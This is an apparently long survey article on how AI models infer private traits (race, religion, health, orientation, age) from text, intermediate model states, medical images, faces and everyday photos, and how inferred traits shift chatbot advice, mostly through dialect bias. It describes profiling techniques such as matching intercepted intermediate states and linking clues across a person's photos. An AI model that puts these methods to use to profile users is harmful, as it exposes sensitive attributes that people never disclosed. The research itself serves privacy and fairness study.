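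A model's internal activity can reveal a writer's attributes even when the text stays private. Some services split a large model across several computers, which pass each other intermediate states (the lists of numbers that one layer hands to the next) instead of the words. Many engineers assume that this protects the user. In *Privacy Risks of Intermediate Representations*, Lyu, Cao and colleagues (2026) inferred attributes by comparing stretches of these states with candidate values and choosing the closest match. Unlike a probe, this attack needs no training examples. Across three models and three sets of real text, the best accuracy for a first guess was between 98.0% and 99.7%.

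Those are the highest figures in this literature, but they probably measure something easier than inference. Matching a candidate value against short stretches of text works best when the text contains that value or something close to it. If the figures reflect such matches, the attack shows that someone who intercepts the states can recover what a person wrote. That is serious, but it is little evidence that they could infer traits the person never mentioned.

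### Race, religion, health and orientation

Most of the special categories have only one or two studies each, and several of those studies report scores that a much cruder method would match.

In the United States, a name is a strong clue to a person's ethnicity, but an ordinary social media post is usually a weak one. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, gave models the names of voters in Florida and North Carolina, where voter files record self-reported race. The best accuracy was 84.7%, against 68.2% for the standard method, which combines surnames with neighbourhoods. The samples were balanced by race, so a model could not score well by answering "White" every time. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026), Claude guessed people's race from their social media posts with a similar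 accuracy of 79%, but 79% of the people were White, so always answering "White" would have scored as well. Claude recognised 96% of the White people and did no better than chance for any other group.

Language models can also infer a writer's political alignment from discussions that are not about politics. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) tested two models and found that accuracy rose substantially when the researchers combined the guesses from many texts by the same user, as expected when combining weak clues.

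The evidence on religion comes mainly from 212 of Zaman and Garimella's Indian donors, who also shared their Google and YouTube histories. The weighted F1 for religion was 0.71 from ChatGPT messages, 0.75 from Google searches and 0.83 from YouTube searches. Roughly four in five Indians are Hindu. If the same was true of the donors, answering "Hindu" for everyone would score 0.71. On that assumption, predictions from the chats were no better than this baseline, while predictions from YouTube searches were.

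The one detailed study on health uses simulated patients. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026) took 240 profiles from a US national health survey. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played each person in a chat about feeling low, with instructions to keep personal details private by default, and GPT-5.4 played the chatbot. GPT-5.4 then read each transcript and tried to infer 21 attributes, giving answers for nine on average. Its first guess was correct for 76.5% of the attributes it answered, and for 94.9% of its answers about past or present mental health conditions.

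To check how realistic the invented chats were, Wang, Keedy and colleagues ran the same analysis on transcripts of real counselling sessions. The two sets contained almost the same amount of personal information, but the kinds of information differed. GPT-5.4 found evidence about mental health conditions in 97.5% of the invented chats and 57.5% of the real sessions, and evidence about the speaker's sex in 25% of the invented chats and 86% of the real sessions. The study therefore probably overstates how much a typical conversation reveals about a person's mental health and understates how much it reveals about other traits. It provides almost no evidence about physical illness, because the model guessed about it in only one of 240 conversations.

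In the same study, guesses about sexual orientation were 93% accurate, with 40 correct in 43 conversations. Most people in a national survey are straight, so always guessing "straight" might have been about as accurate.

People disclose a good deal about their health directly, so a model doesn't have to infer it. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, analysed 179,057 conversations from the 1,057 ChatGPT donors and found personal health data in 21.31% of them. ChatGPT had saved more than 95% of the entries in its memory without an explicit request from the user, and it tended to turn passing remarks about symptoms into lasting diagnoses. A person who mentions a few bad nights may be recorded as having insomnia. Llama 3.3 classified the conversations, so the percentages depend on its accuracy, but the data come from real people's everyday use of ChatGPT.

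### Newer models

Most of the figures for real writers come from models that their makers have since replaced, including GPT-4, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The ads study gives an idea of how much that matters. In one comparison, six people and several models guessed the traits of the same 100 users from the ads in a single browsing session.

| Trait | People (average) | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
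|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 74% | 60% | 75% | 76% |
| Education | 34% | 47% | 51% | 46% |
| Preferred party | 25% | 32% | 31% | 25% |

Newer models closed the gap with people on gender but made no clear progress on party, perhaps because one session of ads contains little information about it. (The people saw the ads themselves and the models read descriptions of them, so the contest was not quite even.)

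*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) tested more recent models on text chosen to mislead them. Three community college students, a man of 45, a woman of 28 and a boy of 17, had each answered an exam question about happiness in a few sentences. The boy's answer was the most formal, and the man's was a joke about hockey tickets. Each of six models had to match the three answers to their writers, and random matching would get one right on average.

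Claude Fable 5 got 94% right, Gemini 3.1 Pro 76% and GPT-5.6 Sol 63%. Grok 4.5, DeepSeek V4 and the older GPT-4o scored between 23% and 35%, mostly because they attributed the boy's answer to an adult, but their average stated confidence was between 73% and 88%. Fable 5 was the only model that was right more often when it was more confident, and only slightly. All six did much worse on the boy's answer when Lee withheld the list of writers and asked for an estimate of each writer's age. Lee counted an estimate for the boy as correct if it was within three years of 17 or gave a range that included 17. Gemini's estimate was correct in 33% of attempts and Fable 5's in 26%, while the three weakest models were never correct.

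Every session used the same three answers, so Fable 5's 94% shows that it solved one puzzle reliably, but doesn't estimate how often it would be right about other writers. Lee stresses this limit, and also had no human results for comparison. The experiment does show that strong current models can look past formal style, and that other models treat it as a sign of age. When Lee added that the answers came from "a community-college biology final", Fable 5's score fell from 94% to 69%.

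Refusals make newer models harder to assess. GPT-5.6 Sol refused to match the writers in 15 of Lee's sessions, sometimes giving the reason that nobody can reliably tell age or gender from an anonymous sample. In the study of race and social media posts, only Claude answered often enough to give usable results.

### Whether people see it coming

Before sending a message, users would need to know which remarks reveal their traits. *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 240 US adults to test whether they do. Each participant read four short texts from SynthPAI and rated how likely a language model was to infer each of the eight attributes from them. The researchers chose texts that, according to the dataset, mostly revealed one attribute each, and did not tell participants this.

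On average, participants spotted the exposed attribute in 48% of cases. Random guessing would have succeeded in 40%, because two of the five possible ratings counted as "likely". Only 8% of participants found all four, against 2.6% expected by chance, and 14% found none, against 13%. They did best on location, at 67%, and worst on occupation, at 21%, which is well below chance. They also marked some attributes as exposed in up to 57% of cases where the dataset did not list them as exposed.

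Some of those false alarms may be faults in the benchmark. For texts that gave away an occupation, participants most often picked age by mistake, which the researchers found hard to explain. But one such text, from an invented taxi driver, begins "Turning 30 was chill for me". Anyone who marked age as exposed was right, but the scoring counted it as an error. This does not affect the low score for occupation, which measures only whether participants noticed the occupation.

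Participants knew they were looking for leaks, which probably made them more alert than people usually are. But they were judging a stranger's invented remarks and had little at stake, which may have made them less alert. Those who used chatbots every day were no better at spotting the exposed attribute than those who rarely did. After learning what each text exposed, 44% of participants were at least slightly concerned about all four texts and 28% were not concerned about any.

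## What image models can tell about the person pictured

Models have inferred traits from medical images using cues that specialists have been unable to find, even when the specialists knew the patients' traits. With text, a reader can usually identify afterwards which remark revealed the writer's trait.

### Sex in the eye, race in the chest

Researchers at Google wanted to estimate the risk of heart disease from photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks on photographs from 284,335 patients to predict several risk factors, including age and sex. The networks distinguished men from women with an AUC of 0.97, both among 12,026 British volunteers, most of them white, and among 999 patients of American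 clinics, most of them Hispanic. In the British group, the networks' age estimates were off by 3.3 years on average, compared with 7.1 years for always guessing the average age.

AI models can predict a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, which retina specialists cannot do. Clinicians know of no distinct difference between male and female retinas, according to *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021). The team repeated the prediction experiment with a tool that needs no programming and reached an AUC of 0.93. An earlier model that used features people had chosen in advance, such as the angles of blood vessels, reached 0.78. For one test image, the new model's prediction counted as an error because it differed from the person's reported sex, but it matched their genetic sex.

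The predictions are less accurate on diseased eyes. Korot and colleagues' model was right for 86.5% of the British volunteers but only 78.6% of patients at Moorfields, a London eye hospital, and 69.4% of those with damage at the centre of the retina. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.80 in a mixed clinical population.

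Race was a bigger surprise, because radiologists widely assumed that nobody could identify a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, used nine collections of X-rays, CT scans and mammograms to train or test models that predicted the race patients had reported. They treated race as a social category, not a genetic one, and compared Asian, Black and White patients. (They left out Hispanic patients because the hospitals had recorded them inconsistently.)

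Models identified Black patients from chest X-rays with an AUC between 0.94 and 0.99. On images from a different hospital, the AUC stayed between 0.96 and 0.98 for Black patients but was as low as 0.91 for Asian patients. For chest CT scans, it was up to 0.96 on the original collection and up to 0.90 on others.

Gichoya and colleagues then looked for the cue the models used to predict race. They tested whether known differences between groups could predict race without the image, and whether the models could still predict it from a damaged image.

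| What the model had to go on | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.94–0.99 |
| Body mass index alone | 0.52–0.55 |
| Diagnoses alone | 0.57–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| Chest X-ray with the brightest areas, such as bone, clipped | 0.94–0.96 |
| Chest X-ray with added noise | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred chest X-ray | 0.64–0.72 |
| Mammogram | 0.81 |
| Breast density and age alone | 0.61 |

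The model could still make the prediction after the researchers degraded the images. Reducing an X-ray to 160 × 160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95, and the model did better than chance even at 4 × 4 pixels. It also performed well on images filtered to leave only fine texture, which the radiologists on the team could not recognize as X-rays. When the researchers cut the images into nine tiles, the model usually did almost as well with one tile as with the whole image. Covering the regions that seemed to matter most lowered the AUC, but not below 0.67. Training on images from a single hospital or a single type of machine made little difference.

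A cue that survives all this probably combines several features. Many faint differences across the image could add up, as many Facebook Likes do. Gichoya and colleagues allow that a combination of features might explain part of the result, but they state flatly in their abstract that the detection is "not due to proxies". That goes further than their tests, which could rule out only the proxies they thought of. When they trained a model on images with an equal distribution of diseases, the AUC was 0.75, so disease may explain more than the separate tests suggest.

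In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, models given heart ultrasounds predicted age and sex accurately, even on images from other institutions. They predicted race less well, and their accuracy fell further on images from other institutions. They seemed to infer race from conditions that are more common in one group than another. Standard heart measurements barely differ by race, so the ultrasounds may have contained little else that indicated it.

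### Do diagnostic models use race?

These results alarmed people because diagnostic models were already known to make different mistakes for different groups. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) found that chest X-ray models were more likely to label ill patients healthy if they were from under-served groups. Gichoya and colleagues connected this bias to models' ability to predict race, writing that models "appear to make use of this capability". But their experiments measured only whether a model could predict race, and they acknowledged that they had not established any new disparity.

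Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) tested the connection on the same patients and images in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. They trained networks to detect disease, froze them, and fitted a probe to predict race from the last internal layer. They then did the same with networks that could not have learned anything about race from X-rays.

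| Network under the probe | AUC, White | AUC, Asian | AUC, Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease model trained on all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease model trained on White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Model trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Untrained network with random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Probes recovered race as well from a network that had never been trained on X-rays as from the disease models. A successful probe therefore shows that general visual features are enough to recover race, but it is not evidence that diagnosis depends on race.

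Glocker and colleagues also trained a model to predict disease, sex and race together. Its AUC for diagnosis stayed within about 0.01 of the ordinary model's, which suggests that race did not help with diagnosis. Inside the combined model, the main differences between healthy and ill patients ran in a separate direction from the differences between races. The combined model also predicted race much better than the probes on the ordinary disease model did, by about 0.17 on average, so the ordinary model held far less information about race than it could have.

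They then re-examined the underdiagnosis. They had set one threshold so that 20% of ill patients overall would wrongly be labelled "no finding". For Black patients, the rate was 23% in Stanford's CheXpert dataset and 25% in MIMIC-CXR, from Boston. After they resampled the test patients so that the racial groups matched in size, age and rate of disease, the rates fell to 20% and 21%. Most of the excess therefore came from differences between the groups of patients. This helps explain the excess, but a hospital's patients are not matched in this way, and the explanation does not help those who are wrongly cleared.

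The gap remained for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). On the resampled Stanford images, the model found 72% of cases among Black patients, 78% among White patients and 80% among Asian patients. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that race information caused this, but warned that their methods could miss weak effects.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 models on the Boston images and found that when a probe could read a trait from a model more accurately, the model also tended to miss disease more unequally across groups. The correlation was 0.82 for age when the label was "no finding", 0.71 for race when it was effusion, and 0.59 for sex when it was a collapsed lung. They concluded that the models were using demographic shortcuts, meaning associations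 that exist in the data but have no clinical basis.

A correlation across models cannot show that encoding a trait causes performance gaps between groups, since some third feature of training could increase both. Age is an especially hard case because older patients have more findings, so a model that detects disease well will also tend to separate old from young. Yang and colleagues' stronger evidence comes from changing how the models were trained. Reweighting the groups or removing information about the trait narrowed the gaps with little loss in AUC, although in some cases the models' risk estimates became less reliable.

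The improvement often did not carry over to other hospitals. In five of the 16 combinations of disease and trait that Yang and colleagues examined, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In another test, a model trained on the Stanford images wrongly cleared ill women and ill men at almost the same rate at Stanford, but on the Boston images it wrongly cleared ill women 3.2 percentage points more often than ill men. Choosing the model that encoded least about the trait gave fairer results at new sites than choosing the model with the smallest fairness gap at the original site. A hospital that buys a model certified as fair elsewhere therefore still has to test it on its own patients.

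### Medical foundation models

Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large network already trained on many images, and add a small classifier for each diagnosis. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared one such model, CheXzero, with three radiologists, who judged sex, age and race from 480 chest X-rays. The radiologists did well on sex, much worse on age and barely better than chance on race. Probes on CheXzero reached AUCs of 0.92 for identifying women, 0.94 for patients aged 18 to 40 and 0.78 for Black patients. On a separate set of 666 X-rays, the model's rate of missed disease varied more between groups than the radiologists' did.

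The comparison on demographics was uneven, because the probe learned from labelled examples and the radiologists had no training in the task. The AUC of 0.78 for Black patients is also no higher than the one Glocker and colleagues got from a network trained on everyday photographs. Still, the comparison shows that a radiologist checking the model's work would not notice if race had influenced it.

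In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) used 230,697 Boston X-rays to test how removing patient traits from foundation models affected diagnoses. For each trait, they subtracted the part of the model's features that a linear formula could predict from the trait, retrained the diagnostic classifier, and measured how far its AUC fell.

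Sex was the easiest trait to predict, with an AUC of 0.942, but removing it lowered diagnostic performance by less than 0.001. Race had an AUC of 0.83, and removing it lowered performance by 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to predict, with an AUC of 0.774, but removing it lowered performance by 0.018, the largest drop for any trait. How strongly a trait was associated with the diagnosis among the patients explained about half of the variation in these drops.

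The subtraction removed only information that a linear formula can capture. A small neural network could still predict sex from the remaining information with an AUC of 0.97, and race with an AUC of 0.91. Kim and colleagues therefore call their measure *linear* use. A more flexible classifier might use that remaining information.

They also found that diagnostic AUC differed by 0.069 on average between the best-served and worst-served of four racial groups, and that removing race left this gap almost unchanged. Some of the gap may be noise. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) point out in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* that the best and worst of several small groups will differ by chance even if the model serves them all equally well.

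Lotfinia and colleagues allowed for this by repeatedly resampling the patients. They tested 117 chest X-ray models separately on the Boston and Stanford images and found no statistically significant racial difference in AUC for any of them. They did find a racial difference in false alarms, where a model reports a condition the patient does not have. The difference was significant for 107 models at one hospital, with a median of 12 extra false alarms per 100 X-rays without the condition, and for 54 models at the other, with a median of 6.

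This combination is possible because a model can rank the patients within each group equally well while giving one group higher scores overall. A single threshold then flags more healthy people in that group. The pattern held even for a network with random weights, so it does not depend on what a foundation model has learned about race. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining the threshold for each group before retraining a model. But a hospital that set a separate threshold for each race would be using race openly.

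The distinction between ranking and thresholds may also explain an apparent conflict over age. Kim and colleagues removed age, heart failure and an irregular heartbeat together, and the differences in AUC between age groups did not shrink. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, erased linear information about age, sex and race from two foundation models and measured errors at a threshold instead. Ill patients under 40 had been wrongly cleared more often than those in the largest age group, and the erasure narrowed this gap from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points with one model and from 13.6 to 10.1 with the other.

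This is the best evidence that a diagnostic model uses a protected characteristic, because removing the information changed who was wrongly cleared. Doctors can also reasonably consider age, but because young people are healthier on average, a model that takes account of age will miss more of the young people who are ill. The same experiment was inconclusive for race. The gap between Black and White patients fell from 9.5 to 4.4 points with one model, which was within the margin of error, and barely changed with the other. The erasure was also incomplete, since in one model a small neural network could still tell men from women with an AUC of 0.994.

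### Sexual orientation from faces

In 2018 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, a co-author of the Facebook Likes study, claimed that a model could detect sexual orientation from a face. They used photographs that white Americans had posted on a dating site. Given one picture of a gay man and one of a straight man, the model picked out the gay man 81% of the time, against 61% for human judges. Like the figures in the Likes study, the 81% measures how well the model sorted pairs, not how well it would find gay men in a general population. Wang and Kosinski argued that the results fitted a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and face shape, but acknowledged that grooming also contributed.

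Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Margaret Mitchell and Alexander Todorov replied in an essay the same year that the way people present themselves could explain much of the result. They surveyed Americans and found that gay and straight people differed in how often they wore make-up, glasses or facial hair, and in the angle from which they took selfies. A camera held slightly below the face makes the chin look larger and the forehead smaller, so a difference in camera angle can look like a difference in bone structure. People also choose dating photographs to attract a particular kind of partner, so the faces in them are usually posed.

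*A Replication Study* (2019) reported that models of the same kind can predict sexual orientation from facial images. This supports the claim that the prediction works, but the dispute was about why it works.

Glasses and camera angles are confounds because they correlate with the trait in the data and can explain the prediction without being part of the trait. A guess based on a confound can still be correct, so a government could identify a gay man from his glasses without measuring his jaw. (EU law now bans some biometric systems that infer sexual orientation.) Confounds do undermine the conclusion about biology and the assumption that the model will work on other pictures. A model that relies on grooming should fail on passport photographs, or when fashions change.

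Testing a model on new data is therefore one of the better ways to check whether it relies on a confound. The retinal models kept most of their accuracy across populations, and the models that read race from chest X-rays kept most of theirs across hospitals. The heart ultrasound models carried over for age and sex but not for race. A model that passes could still rely on a confound that is present in both datasets.

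### Photographs with nobody in them

A picture can reveal its owner's traits even when it shows no people. Suppose someone posts a photo of a kitchen shelf with insulin needles and a calendar of prayer times. The needles suggest diabetes and the calendar suggests a religion, and Article 9 protects information about both. Vision-language models, which process images and text together, can identify the objects and reason about who owns them.

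*Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of whether models can infer personal attributes from images. It used the kind of images that people post online, with clues that did not come from pictures of people, and human annotators labeled the owners' attributes. More capable models guessed more accurately. Staab and Vero, who had led the Reddit study, also worked on this one, and it has the same limits. People supplied the labels, and the images were ones from which somebody could infer something, so the results do not show how much a model could infer from an ordinary holiday photo.

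Vision-language models have improved a great deal since 2024. If that trend has continued, they are now better at inferring traits from photographs, up to the limit set by what the picture contains. *MultiPriv* (2025) evaluated more than 50 of these models on 36 privacy-related attributes, using material in Chinese and English, and found that the main source of risk was reasoning, not perception alone. Models can easily recognise a calendar in a photograph, but the harm comes from linking it to other clues, some of them in other photographs.

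*The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (2025) introduced HolmesEye, a system that combines vision-language models with language models to link details within and between a person's photos. It tries to infer health conditions and psychological traits, among other things, and was significantly more accurate than earlier methods. This improvement is expected, because weak clues are stronger evidence when combined. One picture of a hospital car park suggests little, but twelve taken on the first Monday of each month suggest regular treatment.

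Video supplies many more clues than still images. *The Pervasive Blind Spot* (2025) examines everyday recordings from phones and smart glasses, which researchers had largely not studied. It compares what models can infer from these recordings with what they can infer from still images and with what people can infer. Smart glasses also record the homes and belongings of people who never chose to post anything.

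## When a guessed trait changes the answer

With a diagnostic model, researchers can erase a patient's age or sex from the network and see whether the diagnoses change. Companies seldom let outsiders look inside commercial chatbots, so researchers usually test those by changing the input and comparing the answers.

### The paired-prompt test

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot gives different medical advice to people who write in different dialects. She writes two opening messages that differ only in dialect and follows each with the same question: "I have had a cough for a week. Should I see a doctor?" Other experimenters vary a name, a few word choices or the chat history.

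Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so she can't learn much from a single answer to each version. She asks each version 100 times and gets 62 yeses to the first and 55 to the second. The gap is 7 percentage points, but the margin of error with so few answers is about 14 points, so chance could easily have produced it. With 1,000 answers to each version, she gets 620 and 550 yeses. The gap is still 7 points, but the margin of error is now about 4, so the gap is almost certainly real.

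Almost any change of wording moves a chatbot's answers a little, so the difference she saw is not yet evidence about dialect. She also needs a pair of openings that differ in a way unrelated to identity, such as one from someone who likes red and one from someone who likes blue. If that swap moves the answers by 5 points, an irrelevant change could account for most of the difference she saw.

Even a gap well above that baseline has several possible explanations. A name suggests a person's age and class as well as their race. A dialect may be rare in the training text, so the model handles it badly whoever is writing. People in different groups also talk about different things, and the model may be reacting to the topic. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) controls for topic by using 50 sets of five-turn chats, written by GPT-4o, that stick to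 the same subjects and differ only in small cues, such as a food or a hobby. Every chat ends with a request for five films. The chats are less realistic than ones with real users, since a language model wrote all the users' messages.

Results also depend on which cue conveys the trait. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compares names, explicit statements and chat histories as cues for the same age, gender or ethnicity, and finds that they are not interchangeable. A model that treats two names alike may still treat two dialects differently.

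### Five kinds of advice

In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) used conversations from real people instead of inventing users. They took 8,011 chatbot conversations from PRISM, a dataset whose 1,396 participants had reported their gender, ethnicity, age, religion and other details. They placed each conversation before each of 534 questions, so that the question seemed to come from the same user. They designed the questions so that the right answer would not depend on who was asking, and a doctor checked this for the medical ones. Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen3 (32 billion parameters) had to answer with yes, no or a number.

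For the yes-or-no questions, the researchers recorded the probability the model gave to "yes", so they didn't need to ask each question many times. They then compared groups with a regression, usually controlling for age, gender, ethnicity and the broad type of conversation.

| Domain | Question put to the model | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Should I seek care for this symptom? | Both models tended to send non-White users to a doctor more often than White users, except those of mixed ethnicity; older users got this advice less often |
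| Law | Do I have this legal right? | Qwen3 favoured Black users over White users; Llama 3 favoured women and non-binary users over men |
| Government benefits | Do I qualify? | Both models said yes less often to women and non-binary users than to men |
| Politics | Factual questions on disputed topics | Hispanic, female and non-binary users got more liberal answers; Black and older users got more conservative ones |
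| Salaries | What starting salary should I ask for? | Non-White and older users got lower figures; Llama 3 gave women higher figures than men |

In some domains, answers differed between Black and White users, or between women and men, on more than half of the questions. For non-binary users, a very small group in the data, the share was 10% to 20%.

The "more than half" figure counts questions on which the probability of a "yes" shifted detectably, and with thousands of conversations even a very small shift is detectable. About 5% of questions would show a detectable shift by chance. For medicine and law, Kearney and colleagues had also picked the versions of each question on which the model was least certain, and a model's answer is easiest to change when it is uncertain.

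The average effects were small. The largest salary gap was just over $400. For the other domains, the scales on the gender and ethnicity charts run to about 0.1 in log odds, enough to move a probability from 50% to 52.5%. But averages hide opposite shifts that cancel out, and small shifts still matter on borderline questions, because those are the ones people want advice on.

The cause of the shifts is less clear. Most of the Black participants were from Africa, so the comparison between Black and White users is largely between people on different continents, on questions about American law and benefits. Some users may also have stated their identity in the chat, so the models would not have had to guess it. The regression controlled only for whether a conversation was unguided, about values or about something controversial, and not for its subject. In Neplenbroek and colleagues' 2026 study,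 the subject of a chat affected salary advice far more than the user's group did. Kearney and colleagues therefore have good evidence that some groups get different answers, but weaker evidence that the models' guesses about users' identities caused the differences.

The two models tended to favour the same groups in medicine and politics, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.81 across groups. In law the correlation was −0.52, so groups favoured by one model tended to do worse with the other. An employer or an advice service cannot assume that a bias measured in one model will appear in another.

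### Dialect

Sociolinguists ran paired tests on people long before anyone ran them on chatbots. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) describes a 1999 experiment in which one speaker phoned the same landlords in three dialects. In mostly White areas, the speaker got far fewer appointments when using African American or Chicano English.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) applied the method to language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, published in *Nature*. They paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into standard American English. For example, "I be so happy when I wake up" was paired with a version beginning "I am so happy". They put each version into a prompt that did not mention race, such as "a person who says … tends to be", and measured how likely the model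 was to continue with adjectives such as "lazy" or "intelligent".

The researchers tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives the models linked to African American English were more negative than any stereotype of African Americans psychologists had recorded in surveys since 1933. Yet when asked openly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only favourable words, such as "brilliant". In a mock trial where the only evidence was something the defendant had written, the models convicted 68.7% of those who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of the others. When defendants were guilty of murder, the models chose death over life in prison for 27.7% of those who wrote in African American English and 22.8% of the others.

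No court would decide a case this way, so the percentages are not forecasts. People worried about the trend that larger models showed less open prejudice and more of the hidden kind. Training on human ratings of a model's replies improved what it said about African Americans but had no clear effect on its associations with their dialect. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and text full of errors, and concluded that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the results.

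Later work complicates that conclusion. Abdullah and Orji tested ten open models on 260 sentences, each in four varieties of English, and asked about the speaker as a tenant, neighbour or roommate. Their score for a word is

*q* = ln P(word | dialect) − ln P(word | standard American English),

so a score of 0.18 means that the word is about 20% more likely after the dialect version. On average, negative words were about 17% more likely after African American English, 13% more likely after Nigerian Pidgin, and 15% *less* likely after standard Nigerian English.

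A simple reaction to race would not produce that pattern, because both Nigerian varieties point to Black speakers. Abdullah and Orji think the prestige of a variety matters separately. The models' familiarity with a variety could matter too. African American English and Pidgin were much harder for the models to predict than the other two varieties, and the correlation between difficulty and negative words was 0.92. That figure comes from only four points, one for each variety, and unrelated data would show a correlation that strong about 8% of the time.

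The models also responded inconsistently to Pidgin, which made "loud" more likely as a description of a roommate and "quiet" more likely by almost as much. The effect of African American English was more consistent, with positive words becoming about 11% less likely. As a baseline, Abdullah and Orji swapped "likes red" for "likes blue", and the dialect effects were only modestly larger than the effects of that swap.

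Language models can show more dialect bias when they compare two texts than when they rate each one alone. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits, from 1 to 5, and used the most common of five ratings. They measured the gap between the paired tweets' ratings by dividing the average gap by its spread, a scale on which 0.2 is small and 0.8 large. When the models rated each tweet alone, the gaps were mostly small to moderate, at about 0.6 to 0.7 for how articulate the tweet was and below 0.2 for determination. When the models saw both tweets together, the gaps grew for nearly every trait, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3. An employer who ranks applicants against each other is closer to the side-by-side set-up.

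Naming the dialect widened the side-by-side gaps for two of the models. This seems to contradict Hofmann and colleagues, but they named a race, while Kondapally and colleagues named a way of writing. Developers have trained models hard on race and probably much less on dialect. The largest gaps were also for articulation, incoherence and lack of sophistication, and a model may give casual spelling worse ratings on those traits without associating it with race.

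Dialect does not always bring worse treatment. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked two open models to complete sentences from Wikipedia about race, religion, gender and politics. When the user said he was Black, the models refused more often and their answers were less like the original text. When the user wrote in African American or Singaporean English without stating an identity, the models almost never refused, and their answers were slightly closer to the original than those given to standard English. The answers to dialect speakers were also less sanitised, with more negative content on politics and religion. The study used only one phrasing for each dialect (the African American one begins "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this"), so the results may reflect those two phrasings more than the dialects.

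### Guessed gender and guessed politics

Some models will guess a user's traits from questions that contain no personal clues. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models 212 such questions, including what to know before going on a cruise, and asked for the writer's gender, race, social class, education and type of location. GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 guessed almost every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. When models guessed, they usually described a White, urban, well-educated man.

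Panda and colleagues count every guess as a failure, which is too strict, because the prompt asked for one. When a question gives no clues, the best guess is the most common group, and that may be the only reason a model guesses "White". Their evidence that guesses affect replies is more useful. They compared a model's ordinary reply to a question with its replies when the user was stated to be a man or a woman. The ordinary reply was slightly closer to the version for the gender the model had guessed. When GPT-4.1 mini had guessed a man, for example, the distance was 0.93 to the man's version and 0.96 to the woman's. But the subject of the question could influence both the guess and the reply. A question about software might lead the model to guess a man and also to give the kind of answer that men get, without the model using the guess.

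Karadal and Keküllüoğlu's study of ChatGPT's memory contains a clearer example of a model inferring opinions a user never stated. In a second version of the experiment, the researchers typed the two personas' opinions into ChatGPT's custom instructions, a settings box that applies to every chat, and then asked for three ways to improve the world. ChatGPT suggested securing borders and enforcing immigration laws to the persona with Republican views, and renewable energy and universal education to the persona with Democratic views, though neither had mentioned immigration or climate.

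The same study shows how hard such differences are to measure. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu measured overlap as the words two replies shared, as a fraction of all the words in either. When ChatGPT was given the personas through memory, replies to the two opposed personas overlapped by 0.24 on average. Replies to the Republican persona given through memory overlapped by 0.23 with replies to the same persona given through custom instructions. By that measure, changing the persona's politics made no more difference than changing how ChatGPT was given the persona. ChatGPT's choice of news stories also showed no pattern by persona. Most questions had only one reply per persona, so it is unclear how much of the remaining difference was chance.

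### Habits in place of labels

A model may behave well when a prompt says "Muslim" and badly when it says that someone prays five times a day. *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests for this. Each item describes two people and asks something the story leaves open, such as which of them has trouble remembering things, so the right answer is "unknown". One version names the groups, while the other gives only a characteristic, such as one person having wrinkles and the other smooth skin. Of 140 candidate cues, the researchers kept the 60 that volunteers reliably linked to the same group. No cue for race passed, so the benchmark leaves race out.

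The bias score combines how often a model guesses with how often its guesses fit the stereotype:

bias = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × share of guesses that fit − 1).

| Model | Accuracy, group named | Accuracy, characteristic only | Bias, group named | Bias, characteristic only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight open models (average) | 87% | 27% | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 98% | 68% | 0.02 | 0.10 |
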